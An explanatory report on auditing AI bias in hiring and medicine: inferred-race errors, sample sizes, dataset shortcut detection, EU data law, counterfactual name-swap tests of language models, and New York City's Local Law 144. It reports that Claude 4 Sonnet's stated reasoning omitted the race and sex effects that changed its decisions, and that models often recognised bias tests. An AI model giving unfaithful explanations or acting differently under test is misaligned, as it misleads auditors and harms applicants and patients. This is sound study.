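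Errors like these can turn a failed audit into a pass. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. If the labels mix Black and white people as they did in North Carolina, about 23% of the applicants labelled Black are white, and 11% of those labelled white are Black. The auditor will measure these selection rates:

$$\text{labelled Black: } 0.77 \times 45\% + 0.23 \times 60\% \approx 48\%$$

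$$\text{labelled white: } 0.89 \times 60\% + 0.11 \times 45\% \approx 58\%$$

The measured ratio is 0.83, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule.

This calculation assumes that the labelling errors are unrelated to whom the tool recommends. If they are related, the measured gap can also be too large. Xin and colleagues assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for their postcode, age and sex, then calculated how much more each minority group paid per month than white voters. The middle column shows the effect of mixing alone.

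| | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |

Inferred race understated the gap for Asian and Hispanic voters but overstated it for Black voters, probably because the software tends to assign people to the main racial group in their area. The voters it labels Black therefore live disproportionately in mostly Black postcodes, where premiums differ for other reasons as well. This dataset is an extreme case because the premium depends only on postcode, age and sex. A hiring tool that ignores addresses should be less affected, though one that considers schools or commuting distance might not be.

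Other evidence is also mixed. *STRATA* cites a study of small-business lending in which the errors biased estimates of the approval gap by up to 43%. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) finds that BISG generally understates disparities, and proposes a correction that reduced the error by up to 84% in estimates of racial differences in party registration. The correction assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. That is reasonable for party registration but risky for hiring, where the name itself may influence a recruiter or a model.

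*De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) defends inference as an efficient way to fill gaps while self-reported data accumulate, though it acknowledges that inference adds statistical bias. That seems right if the auditor can measure the errors, which would mean asking a few thousand people their race, then checking how often the inferred labels are wrong and whether the errors are related to the tool's recommendations. Without this check, a ratio near 0.8 based on inferred race is weak evidence for or against bias. New York avoids the problem by not allowing inferred race in its audits.

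### Misrecorded race and missing disability

Errors in health records mix groups in the same way, and they distort results most for small groups. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 white patients and 100 Native American patients with a disease, and a model detects 80% of the white cases and 60% of the Native American ones. If staff record 1% of the white patients as Native American, half of the patients in the Native American category are white. The measured sensitivity for that category rises to 70%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10.

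Alderman and colleagues say that data about underserved groups are more likely to be missing or wrong. The categories used to define groups also vary. One count found that 60 papers on algorithmic fairness used 14 different racial classifications, none of which matched the US census (cited in Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025, *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*).

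Data on disability are even scarcer. Mahamadou and colleagues reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI, of which 49 compared patients by sex, 47 by race or ethnicity, 26 by age and one by handedness. The list of categories doesn't include disability, although a few studies grouped patients by a condition such as Parkinson's disease.

Data on disability may be incomplete because applicants fear that disclosing a disability will cost them the job, and because people with limited mobility are less able to attend the appointments that produce research data. A single yes-or-no question about disability also groups together blindness, chronic pain and dyslexia, which could affect an applicant's score on a computer game in completely different ways. Testing the tool with disabled volunteers may therefore reveal more than a selection rate for everyone who answered yes.

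### How many records are enough

The number of patients an auditor needs depends on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate a sensitivity $p$ to within a margin $d$, with 95% confidence, the number of patients who have the condition must be about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.05^2} \approx 246$$

for a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points. If 5% of the group has the condition, the auditor needs 246 / 0.05 = 4,920 patients from that group. If the group makes up 4% of all patients, that means a dataset of about 123,000 records. An auditor who can request one group's records separately needs only the 4,920.

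Comparing two groups is harder, because both estimates are uncertain. With 246 cases in each group, the margin of error on the gap between them is about 7 percentage points. Most audits have far less data. Tuttle and colleagues' study included 77 stays with sepsis among Black patients, which gives a margin of about 11 points on that group's sensitivity alone.

The amount of data needed grows quickly for intersectional groups. In this example, half of the group are women, a quarter of those women are over 65, and the condition is equally common throughout.

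| | Share of all patients | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole group | 4% | 123,000 |
| Women in the group | 2% | 246,000 |
| Women over 65 in the group | 0.5% | 984,000 |

A hospital with 123,000 records would have about 31 cases among older women, so its estimate for them would have a margin of error of 14 percentage points. It could combine its data with data from other hospitals, but that could hide differences between the hospitals. Researchers often merge small groups of patients instead, which can hide the disparities in each group.

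Hiring audits need fewer records, since everyone the tool assessed counts towards the selection rate. Estimating a rate near 50% to within 5 points takes about 385 people. New York's rule requires a result for a category of 20 people in an audit of 1,000 applicants, although the margin of error would be about 22 points. The rule also lets the auditor leave out a category of 385 if the audit covers more than about 19,000 applicants. BABL AI left 729 Native American or Alaska Native women out of the pymetrics audit, although that was enough people to estimate their selection rate to within 4 points.

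Galdon Clavell and González Sendino give census figures for New York City in which women of two or more races make up less than 2% of the population, as do men of two or more races. Together, the two groups make up more than 3%. If applicants matched the population, the rule would require an auditor to include people of two or more races when comparing races but would allow the auditor to leave them out when comparing combinations of race and sex.

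Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to drop the 2% rule, but in small audits, dropping it would produce ratios based on two or three people. A minimum number of people per group would work better than a minimum share, with raw counts published for groups below the minimum. In healthcare, Alderman and colleagues similarly ask for results for each group, with confidence intervals, and an explanation wherever a group has no data.

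### Auditing a dataset before there is a model

Developers can check data for some problems before they train a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA built to do this. It looks for shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) gives the example of skin photographs from two clinics, one of which treated mostly high-risk patients and often placed a ruler beside the lesion. A model trained on these photographs could learn to treat rulers as a sign of cancer.

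G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. If $A$ is the attribute and $Y$ the label, it starts from their mutual information:

$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose 80% of lesions are malignant at one clinic and 20% at another of the same size, so half are malignant overall. The uncertainty about whether a lesion is malignant is then 1 bit. Knowing the clinic reduces it to 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. The published scores also adjust for chance.

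Detectability measures how well a model can predict the attribute from the image or record. The software divides the data into several parts, trains a model on all but one to predict the attribute, and tests it on the part left out. It repeats this until it has a prediction for every record, then calculates the mutual information between the predictions and the true values. If the disease affects the image, the software trains separate models for benign and malignant cases. Otherwise a model could, for example, predict the patient's age just by recognising cancer.

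An attribute is a likely shortcut if it scores high on both. Drenkow and colleagues tested G-AUDIT on a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, excluding those with missing attributes. Some of the results were:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
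| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size probably reveal which camera or clinic an image came from, even though the researchers had resized every image. To estimate the possible damage, they added an artificial marker to the data, trained models with it, then reversed the marker's relationship to the disease in the test data. For a marker as informative as the year or image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the marker was perfectly detectable and the pattern is unlikely to reverse completely in a real clinic.

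In a set of medical notes, clinical specialty was a more likely shortcut than race or sex for two of three tasks involving stigmatising language. But every obstetrics patient was female and about 95% of paediatrics patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat groups differently.

A low score doesn't rule out poor performance for a group. Skin colour had a utility of zero, which means it revealed almost nothing about which lesions were malignant, but a model could still perform badly on dark skin if the collection contained few examples of it. High scores also need an expert to interpret them, since age, for example, is a real risk factor for skin cancer as well as a possible shortcut. G-AUDIT can assess only recorded attributes.

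Of the 29 STANDING Together recommendations, 18 are for people who create health datasets. They should record where the data came from, which groups are missing, whether some groups have more missing data than others, and which labels may be biased. The other 11 are for people who use the data to build or test AI. They should name the groups at risk in advance, report results for each one, check other groups for disparities, and plan how to deal with any disparities they find.

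The recommendations don't specify which characteristics to record or how many patients are enough, because these depend on the disease and the country. This makes them widely usable but hard to enforce. They are also voluntary unless a regulator or funder adopts them, and they are based on expert agreement rather than evidence that following them reduces bias. They would still help an auditor, who otherwise can't tell whether a group was never in the data or was merged into "other".

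*State of abdominal CT datasets*, a review of public collections of abdominal scans, found a high risk of at least three kinds of bias in nine collections, about half of those it rated.

### Privacy law

Collecting data on people's race, health or sexual orientation creates its own risks, and laws written to prevent discrimination or protect privacy sometimes restrict auditors' access to the data they need. As Xin and colleagues explain, US law generally bars lenders from asking applicants' race for most loans but requires them to record it for mortgages. Regulators investigating car loans therefore had to infer race.

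EU data protection law prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin and health, unless an exception applies. This mainly affects audits by race, disability, religion or sexual orientation, because age and sex are not special categories. The EU AI Act originally let providers of high-risk AI systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

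The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026. The exception is now in Article 4a and covers providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), so both a tool's vendor and the employer or hospital that uses it can rely on the exception. The European Commission had proposed relaxing the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The EU's data protection authorities objected in January, as the National Law Review reported, and lawmakers kept the stricter test.

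One condition for using sensitive data under ai-act-law.eu's text of *Art. 4a AI Act* is that other data, including synthetic data, would not do the job effectively. Audits of real disparities in a tool's use should often meet that condition, since data on invented applicants can't show what happened to real ones. The article doesn't oblige applicants or patients to provide sensitive data, so an employer that has never asked about ethnicity still has no ethnicity data to analyse. An academic or journalist who is neither a provider nor a deployer would probably need a different legal basis.

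A trusted third party could reduce the risk by holding the sensitive data, an option that Xin and colleagues take from UK government work. The vendor would send its scores to the third party, which would match them to each person's race and return only each group's results. Even group results can expose people when the groups are small. If a company publishes a selection rate of zero for three disabled applicants, anyone who knows one of them learns that the tool rejected that person.

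## Testing with altered résumés and patient records

An auditor who has no data on applicants' race or disability can still check whether a tool reacts to signs of them. In a counterfactual test, the auditor changes only a sign of group membership in a record and checks whether the output changes. The test doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, which is an advantage in emergency triage. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) points out that the human urgency ratings usually used as the standard there contain gender bias themselves.

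### How the test works

1. Prepare base records that give no sign of the person's group. Some researchers use real résumés without names, and others invent candidates or patients. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a chain of language models that writes neutral résumés and then adds one characteristic at a time.
2. Choose the signal, such as a name, a pronoun, a stated race or a mention that the patient is homeless. Several names per group are better than one, because a model may react to one particular name.
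3. Submit every version separately, with identical instructions.
4. Submit some versions more than once, to measure how often the answer changes when the record doesn't.
5. Compare the versions of each record with one another, and correct for the number of comparisons.

Auditors often skip the fourth step, although language models can answer the same question differently each time. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study of a clinical AI agent that changed its action in 8.7% of repeated runs, and in 17.9% for decisions about caution with controlled drugs. If changing a patient's race altered 15% of those decisions, split evenly between the two directions, the auditor would have no evidence of bias.

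The fifth step uses only the pairs in which the two versions got different answers. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the version with a white-sounding name succeeded, $c$ the number in which only the version with a Black-sounding name did, and $n$ the number of all pairs. The gap in success rates and McNemar's test of whether chance could explain it are

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad \chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

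In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, 24,024 pairs of résumés that differed only in whether the name sounded white or Black. The model selected only the candidate with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap is 2.12 percentage points, and $\chi^2$ is about 186, far above the usual cut-off for statistical significance of 3.84. Its decisions on the two résumés differed in 5.8% of pairs, so the name affected more individual decisions than the gap suggests, though some of those differences may be noise.

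### From employers to language models

In one of the field experiments that inspired the method, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran the 83,000-application experiment that Bommasani and colleagues used as a comparison for pymetrics. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives 2.1 percentage points as the amount by which distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate. Gao and colleagues give a gap of 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation.

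An experimenter can send only a few applications for each vacancy before an employer becomes suspicious, and different recruiters may read them. A language model can assess the same résumé under every name in separate requests, with no record of the earlier ones. Keita and colleagues planned 1,490,400 requests, about 18 times the number of applications in the Kline experiment.

Field experiments have the advantage of recording what real employers did. Most tests of language models use a general-purpose model with instructions the researchers wrote, but a vendor's product may use the same model with different instructions.

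### Language models as recruiters

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) ran an early test on three models that search for résumés by comparing texts. Keita and colleagues report that these models favored female-associated names in 11.1% of cases and male-associated names or neither in the rest. Gaebler and colleagues (2024) had language models assess applicants for teaching jobs and found moderate differences in favor of women and minorities.

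Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on about 6,000 real job postings. Each model played a hiring manager and answered yes or no to a phone interview. Some of the results were:

| Model | Released | White success rate minus Black success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16 points (not significant) |
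| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points (not significant) |

Nine of the 13 models released since 2024 favored Black-sounding names by a statistically significant margin, although two of those results would not remain significant after a correction for 14 tests. None of the 13 significantly favored white-sounding names. The results by sex were similar. GPT-3.5 favored men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 newer models tested favored women, by up to 5.80 points.

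Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations of models. They suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of the models went too far, and that later training brought some models closer to neutral. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and their study included only one model from the older generation.

#### Adding realistic detail

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found much larger gaps when they told models more about the employer. They first gave the models real IT résumés under different names and told them not to discriminate. In this simple version, four open models' interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by at most about 2 percentage points.

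The researchers then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The gap for Mistral Small, one of the open models, rose from 2 points to 11, in favor of Black candidates. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. When the researchers asked the models to reason before answering, the commercial models' gaps disappeared, but they returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Wherever realistic detail produced a gap, it favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men, by up to 12 points.

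Meta's description included phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have explained the direction of the gaps. When Karvonen and Marks removed those phrases, the gaps stayed about the same size.

An auditor has to compare the models' decisions to find this bias, because reading their explanations would not expose it. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

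These experiments still left out a good deal of real hiring, including detailed job descriptions.

#### The newest tests

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used 12 invented profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and 40 pairs of first names and surnames. The models rated each applicant from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, and ranked applicants in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, where the models shortlisted 56% of applicants overall, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

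To check that the test could detect bias, Vohra and Ravikiran planted known disparities in the triage rankings. The test measured a disparity of 0.50 places as 0.48, and one of 0.10 as 0.08, which it could not distinguish from zero. The models could therefore still have small biases, and in hiring they rated candidates with Black names slightly higher, by 0.047 points out of 5. But they showed no gaps close to the 12-point ones that Karvonen and Marks found. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from simpler prompts.

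Keita and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction when they asked about pay. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and used five mostly older models to estimate a salary for each version. All five models gave higher average estimates for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert.

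However, besides the name, title and pronouns, the male and female versions also differed in their descriptions, which used gender-typical words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. To separate the two effects, the researchers put male names on female descriptions and female names on male descriptions for 300 résumés. Male descriptions raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role tested, and male names did so in four. Where the names had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Part of the gap therefore came from wording such as "business leader", which an employer could reasonably consider relevant.

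### Why the direction of bias differs

The age of the model can't be the only explanation, because Nghiem and colleagues (2024) found bias in both directions in the same study. Models favored some groups when choosing between candidates but recommended lower salaries for them when assessing candidates one at a time.

An earlier study of charitable aid suggested that models generally favor minorities when rating people separately but penalize some of them when ranking people side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran designed their experiment to test this and did not find the reversal in hiring, lending or triage. However, they allowed ties, and the earlier study may have found a penalty partly because it forced models to rank identical applications.

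The wording of the job advertisement can also change the direction of the bias. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), some models favored non-white candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language, and some penalized them when it used coded language about cultural fit. An auditor who tested only one advertisement could therefore report bias in either direction, depending on its wording.

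Researchers also signal group membership in different ways. Young and Matthews cite an analysis of 14.8 million prompts in which different signals of the same group, such as a name or an explicit statement, gave results that differed in size and direction. One possible reason is that developers train models to respond carefully when a request states someone's race, and a name may not trigger the same caution.

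Models may also behave differently when a request looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under names associated with different races, then asked what the request was for. The models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the applications also varied in quality, this fell to 2%. The models ranked the identical applications equally every time, but they also did so when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference.

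Finally, the test itself can create a difference. The applicant listed first gained 0.11 places in the rankings, about twice the largest effect of race or sex in standardized terms, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's own checks, the Black and white names in the sample were on different applications, which made it seem that rewording the instructions lowered Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01.

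Because so many details can change the result, an auditor should test the tool exactly as the employer uses it, with the same model version, instructions and question. An auditor who finds no bias in GPT-5.6 in general would still know little about a product that gives the model a company's culture statement and asks for the top 10% of candidates.

### Emergency patients with different backgrounds

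Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) ran one of the largest clinical tests, reported in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*. They asked nine models four questions about each emergency patient: how urgent the case was, which tests to order, whether to admit the patient, and whether a mental health assessment was needed.

The first version of the study used 500 invented cases. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the version published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 used 1,000 cases with 32 patient descriptions each and produced more than 1.7 million outputs. Half of the cases were real, TechTarget reported, and one of the 32 descriptions was a control with no social details.

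The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive treatment or a mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They more often recommended scans such as CT or MRI for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further tests for low-income patients.

In the 2024 version, GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for a homeless patient than for the control. The effect of race on urgency ratings was much smaller. Only two of the nine models rated urgency significantly differently for any group, and one of them rated it 2.7% higher for Black patients.

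#### Differences that medicine can justify

Different recommendations for different patients are not always biased. A young woman with abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test that a man with the same pain doesn't. A homeless patient may need a hospital bed for a wound that someone else could look after at home. Recommending a CT scan for a richer patient but not for a poorer one with the same symptoms is much harder to justify medically.

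*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* argues that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences that Omar and colleagues found. This is convincing for the differences in scans by income, but it may not hold for every difference involving homelessness, since housing affects what care a patient can manage after leaving hospital.

Some details are hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant to a decision. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) tests how models rate the urgency of children's cases when the record is altered to show a different mode of arrival, number of previous visits, or level of crowding in the department. Arrival by ambulance may mean that a child is sicker, but crowding doesn't make a child less ill.

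One solution is to ask clinicians, before anyone runs the model, which decisions each detail should affect, and then test for bias in the other decisions. Another is to judge the changes in the model's output by what later happened to the patients. Young and Matthews cite a triage audit of this kind, which found harmful changes in priority when a record mentioned homelessness, psychiatric history or drug use, but not when the auditors changed the patient's race, language or insurance.

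#### A newer test on pain

Doctors in the United States give Black and Hispanic patients less treatment for pain than white patients, so a model trained on medical text might learn to do the same. An earlier study had found differences between groups in the output of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Young and Matthews tested 17 newer models in 24 configurations, on six cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians. They gave the patients one of four races and one of two sexes, either stated directly or signaled only by name.

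None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main multi-model study was significant after correction across models. Ratings of pain severity were equivalent to within one point on a 0-to-10 scale. The evidence on opioids was weaker because an initial study of four models could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The few differences that were significant when the researchers corrected within a single model favored Black patients.

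The choice of model and settings made far more difference than the patient's race. The same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and settings. A hospital that changed its model could therefore change treatment for everyone, even if a bias audit found no gap between groups before or after.

These results don't contradict those of Omar and colleagues. Young and Matthews asked only about pain, and they did not vary housing, income or sexual orientation, which produced some of the largest differences in the earlier study.

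### AgentFairBench and decisions by AI agents

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on hiring, lending and medical triage. It records what a model decides and ignores how it explains the decision, because a model could describe two applicants in equally positive terms and still select only one for an interview. Each invented profile comes in six versions, with Black, Hispanic or white names for men and women, and the model returns both a yes-or-no decision and a score.

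The model decides in four ways: immediately, after step-by-step reasoning, after an imagined debate between a supporter and a skeptic, or with the option to request one more piece of information. Another condition uses longer instructions that don't ask for reasoning, to check whether length alone changes the result.

Morla and colleagues also corrected an error that other audits could easily make. They had compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs, found a ratio of about 2.4, and concluded that the disparity was substantial. But a spread across six scores is larger by chance alone. The highest and lowest of six dice differ by 4.1 on average, while two dice differ by only 1.9. If $R_k$ is the range of $k$ scores that follow a bell curve, the expected ratio with no bias at all is

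$$\frac{E[R_6]}{E[R_2]} = \frac{2.534}{1.128} \approx 2.25$$

Nearly all of the apparent disparity was therefore an artifact. The corrected method compares the six groups with six scores drawn from repeated runs. A permutation test like KAISEN's then checks whether the same groups consistently score higher.

The researchers collected 7,909 decisions from four models. They tested 34 combinations of model, subject and way of deciding, and four showed a consistent difference between groups after correction. All four were in hiring, and in each, white men's names had the lowest average score, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one, the model advanced 50.0% of applications with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, an impact ratio of 0.77. That fails the four-fifths rule, but the rates come from only 24 invented profiles.

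The researchers had predicted that more elaborate ways of deciding would increase bias, but they found no such pattern. However, the benchmark does not yet test an agent at work, because every decision is a single request and a model that asks for more information never receives it. A real recruiting agent might search for candidates, open their files and write to some of them, and bias could enter at any of those steps.

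### What changing a name leaves out

A name that signals race often signals social class too. When Morla and colleagues tested how people perceived the names in their study, perceived class varied with perceived race. A difference in results between Emily and Lakisha may therefore reflect a reaction to both. Using many names per group prevents one unusual name from deciding the result, but it doesn't separate race from class if most of the names signal both.

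Names can't signal disability and are a poor guide to age. These are serious omissions because a review cited by Keita and colleagues found, across field experiments, that discrimination against disabled and older applicants was at least as severe as ethnic discrimination. An auditor can state an age or mention a disability-related award in the record, but real applicants often leave such details out.

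The mix of invented records also affects the result. If a model treats names differently only for applicants close to the cut-off, the measured gap depends on how many borderline résumés the researchers wrote.

Most importantly, a tool can pass the test and still disadvantage a group through traits that are more common in that group. Suppose a tool advances 60% of applicants with continuous employment and 20% of those with a career gap, whatever their names. If 40% of the women and 10% of the men who apply have a gap, the selection rates are

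$$\text{women: } 0.6 \times 60\% + 0.4 \times 20\% = 44\%, \qquad \text{men: } 0.9 \times 60\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 56\%$$

The tool's impact ratio is 0.79, so it fails the four-fifths rule. But changing the name on any résumé from Emily to Greg would not change the result. To detect this disparity, the auditor has to compare real applicants or change the career gap along with the name.

Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and varied a detail correlated with race. They added membership in an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favored candidates from the Black colleges, so hiding names would not have made the decisions neutral.

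#### Auditing one decision at a time

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, applies the counterfactual test to real records. The software takes one person's record, replaces protected characteristics and details closely linked to them with those of the most favored group, and calculates the score again. If $s(x)$ is the original score and $s(x')$ the new one, the shift is

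$$\Delta = s(x) - s(x')$$

Suppose an applicant scores 68, the cut-off is 70, and the altered record scores 74. The shift is −6, and the software flags the rejection because the altered record would have passed. If altering another applicant's record raised the score from 30 to 36, the shift would be the same, but the software would not flag the rejection because 36 is still below the cut-off. A flag gives a rejected applicant something specific to challenge, which an impact ratio for thousands of people does not.

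Barach tested the method on US census records, treating an income above $50,000 as a successful job application. Reviewing the 5% of decisions that the software ranked highest would uncover 55% of the people harmed by the protected details, compared with 6% if reviewers chose cases by group. But Barach defined harm by the same recalculation that the software uses, so the result shows that the ranking is efficient but doesn't provide independent evidence that the flagged decisions were unfair.

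The method also requires someone to decide which details indicate group membership and which are qualifications. Barach counted education and weekly working hours as qualifications, although both can differ between groups. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially but left it below the legal threshold, because the remaining details still partly revealed group membership.

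## New York City's compulsory audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law. The City Council passed the law by 38 votes to 4 in November 2021 (Fortune, 2021). *NYC Local Law 144* (New York City Council, 2021) defines a bias audit in two sentences. The Council left the details to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which published two drafts of its rules, adopted a third version in April 2023 and began enforcing it that July.

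An employer or employment agency may use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year and the employer or agency has published a summary of the results and notified candidates who live in the city.

### Which tools count

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a "simplified output" about a person, such as a score or a recommendation. Under NYC DCWP's rules, a computer must also have helped choose the inputs and the weight given to each. A formula that a manager wrote by hand is therefore exempt. *Auditing Work* (2024), an interview study of people who work with the law, points out that this exempts even weights that someone set in order to discriminate. The paper's claim that the definition narrows the law to deep learning seems too strong, because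 a computer also chooses the weights in an ordinary regression.

The employer must also use the output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the rules, this means relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. Some hypothetical cases show how much depends on the wording:

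| How the employer uses the tool's score | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|
| Rejects everyone who scores below 60 | Yes, the score is the only factor |
| Score 40%, interview 30%, skills test 30% | Yes, the score has the most weight |
| Score 30%, interview 35%, skills test 35% | No |
| Score 50%, interview 50% | No, the two have equal weight |
| A recruiter wants to interview someone but drops the idea because of a low score | Yes, the score overrules the recruiter |

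An employer who lowered a score's weight from 51% to 50% could stop auditing the tool, although the tool would affect applicants almost as much as before. Many decisions have no explicit weights. A recruiter who reads a score next to a résumé may not know which mattered more. According to *Auditing Work*, two employers could use the same model from the same vendor and disagree about whether the law applies to them.

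Ranked lists are especially hard to classify. If 2,000 people apply and a recruiter reads only the top 50 applications, the employer can say the recruiter makes the decision. But the ranking was the only factor considered for the other 1,950, which seems to meet the first part of the test. The employer makes the initial judgment about whether the law covers the tool, and usually nobody checks it.

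The job must also have a connection to the city. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says in its guidance that the law applies if the job is at an office in the city at least part of the time, or is remote but attached to one. The law also applies to employment agencies located in the city.

### The yearly audit

The groups compared in an audit come from the federal form on which employers report the makeup of their workforce. An auditor has to compare two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio from selection rates or, if the tool only gives scores, from the share of people above the median score. If a tool sorts people into types, such as leadership styles, the auditor repeats the calculations for each type. The auditor also has to count the people whose sex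 or race is unknown.

The audit normally has to use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. The records can come from several employers, but an employer that has already used the tool can rely on such an audit only if it contributed its own records. For example, an employment agency that began using a tool six months ago, relying on an audit that was then four months old, needs a new audit within two months. If its six months of records aren't enough, it can combine them with other employers' data or use test data, meaning any data that didn't come from real use of the tool.

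The department has set no standard for how to create test data or how many records make test data unnecessary. The auditor decides, and the published summary must explain the choice. An employer with three years of adequate records can't use test data, but the guidance allows it when too little historical data is available, including when the employer doesn't collect applicants' demographic details. New York also bars auditors from inferring race, so an employer could assess thousands of real people and still publish results for invented ones. This gives employers that would rather not know how their tools treat different groups a reason not to collect demographic details.

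### Publication, notice and fines

The employer has to post the audit summary on the employment section of its website, or link to it from there, and keep it up for at least six months after last using the tool. Employers don't have to send audits to the city, and there is no central register, as *Auditing Work* notes. Anyone who wants to compare tools has to search employers' websites one by one.

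At least ten business days before using a tool, employers must also tell candidates that they will use it and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. This applies only to city residents, so a New Jersey resident applying for a job in Manhattan may not be told. The employer can send the notice by post or email, include it in the job advertisement, or post a general notice on its website. A general notice doesn't have to mention a particular job, so the same one could cover years of vacancies. Employers must also publish the type and source of the data the tool uses, how long they keep the data, and instructions for requesting this information in writing. If they withhold any of it for legal reasons, they must explain why, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023).

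The notice must tell candidates how to request a different selection process, but the rules expressly don't require employers to provide one. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, overstates this provision by calling it a right to opt out. Other laws may still entitle a disabled candidate to an accommodation.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and for any others on the same day, then $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of using a tool without a valid audit counts as a separate violation. Thirty days would therefore cost at most

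$$\$500 + 29 \times \$1{,}500 = \$44{,}000$$

Fines for missing notices could be far higher. One auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work* thought it was unclear whether the fines apply per candidate. If they do, an employer that failed to notify 1,000 candidates on the first day could be fined $500,000.

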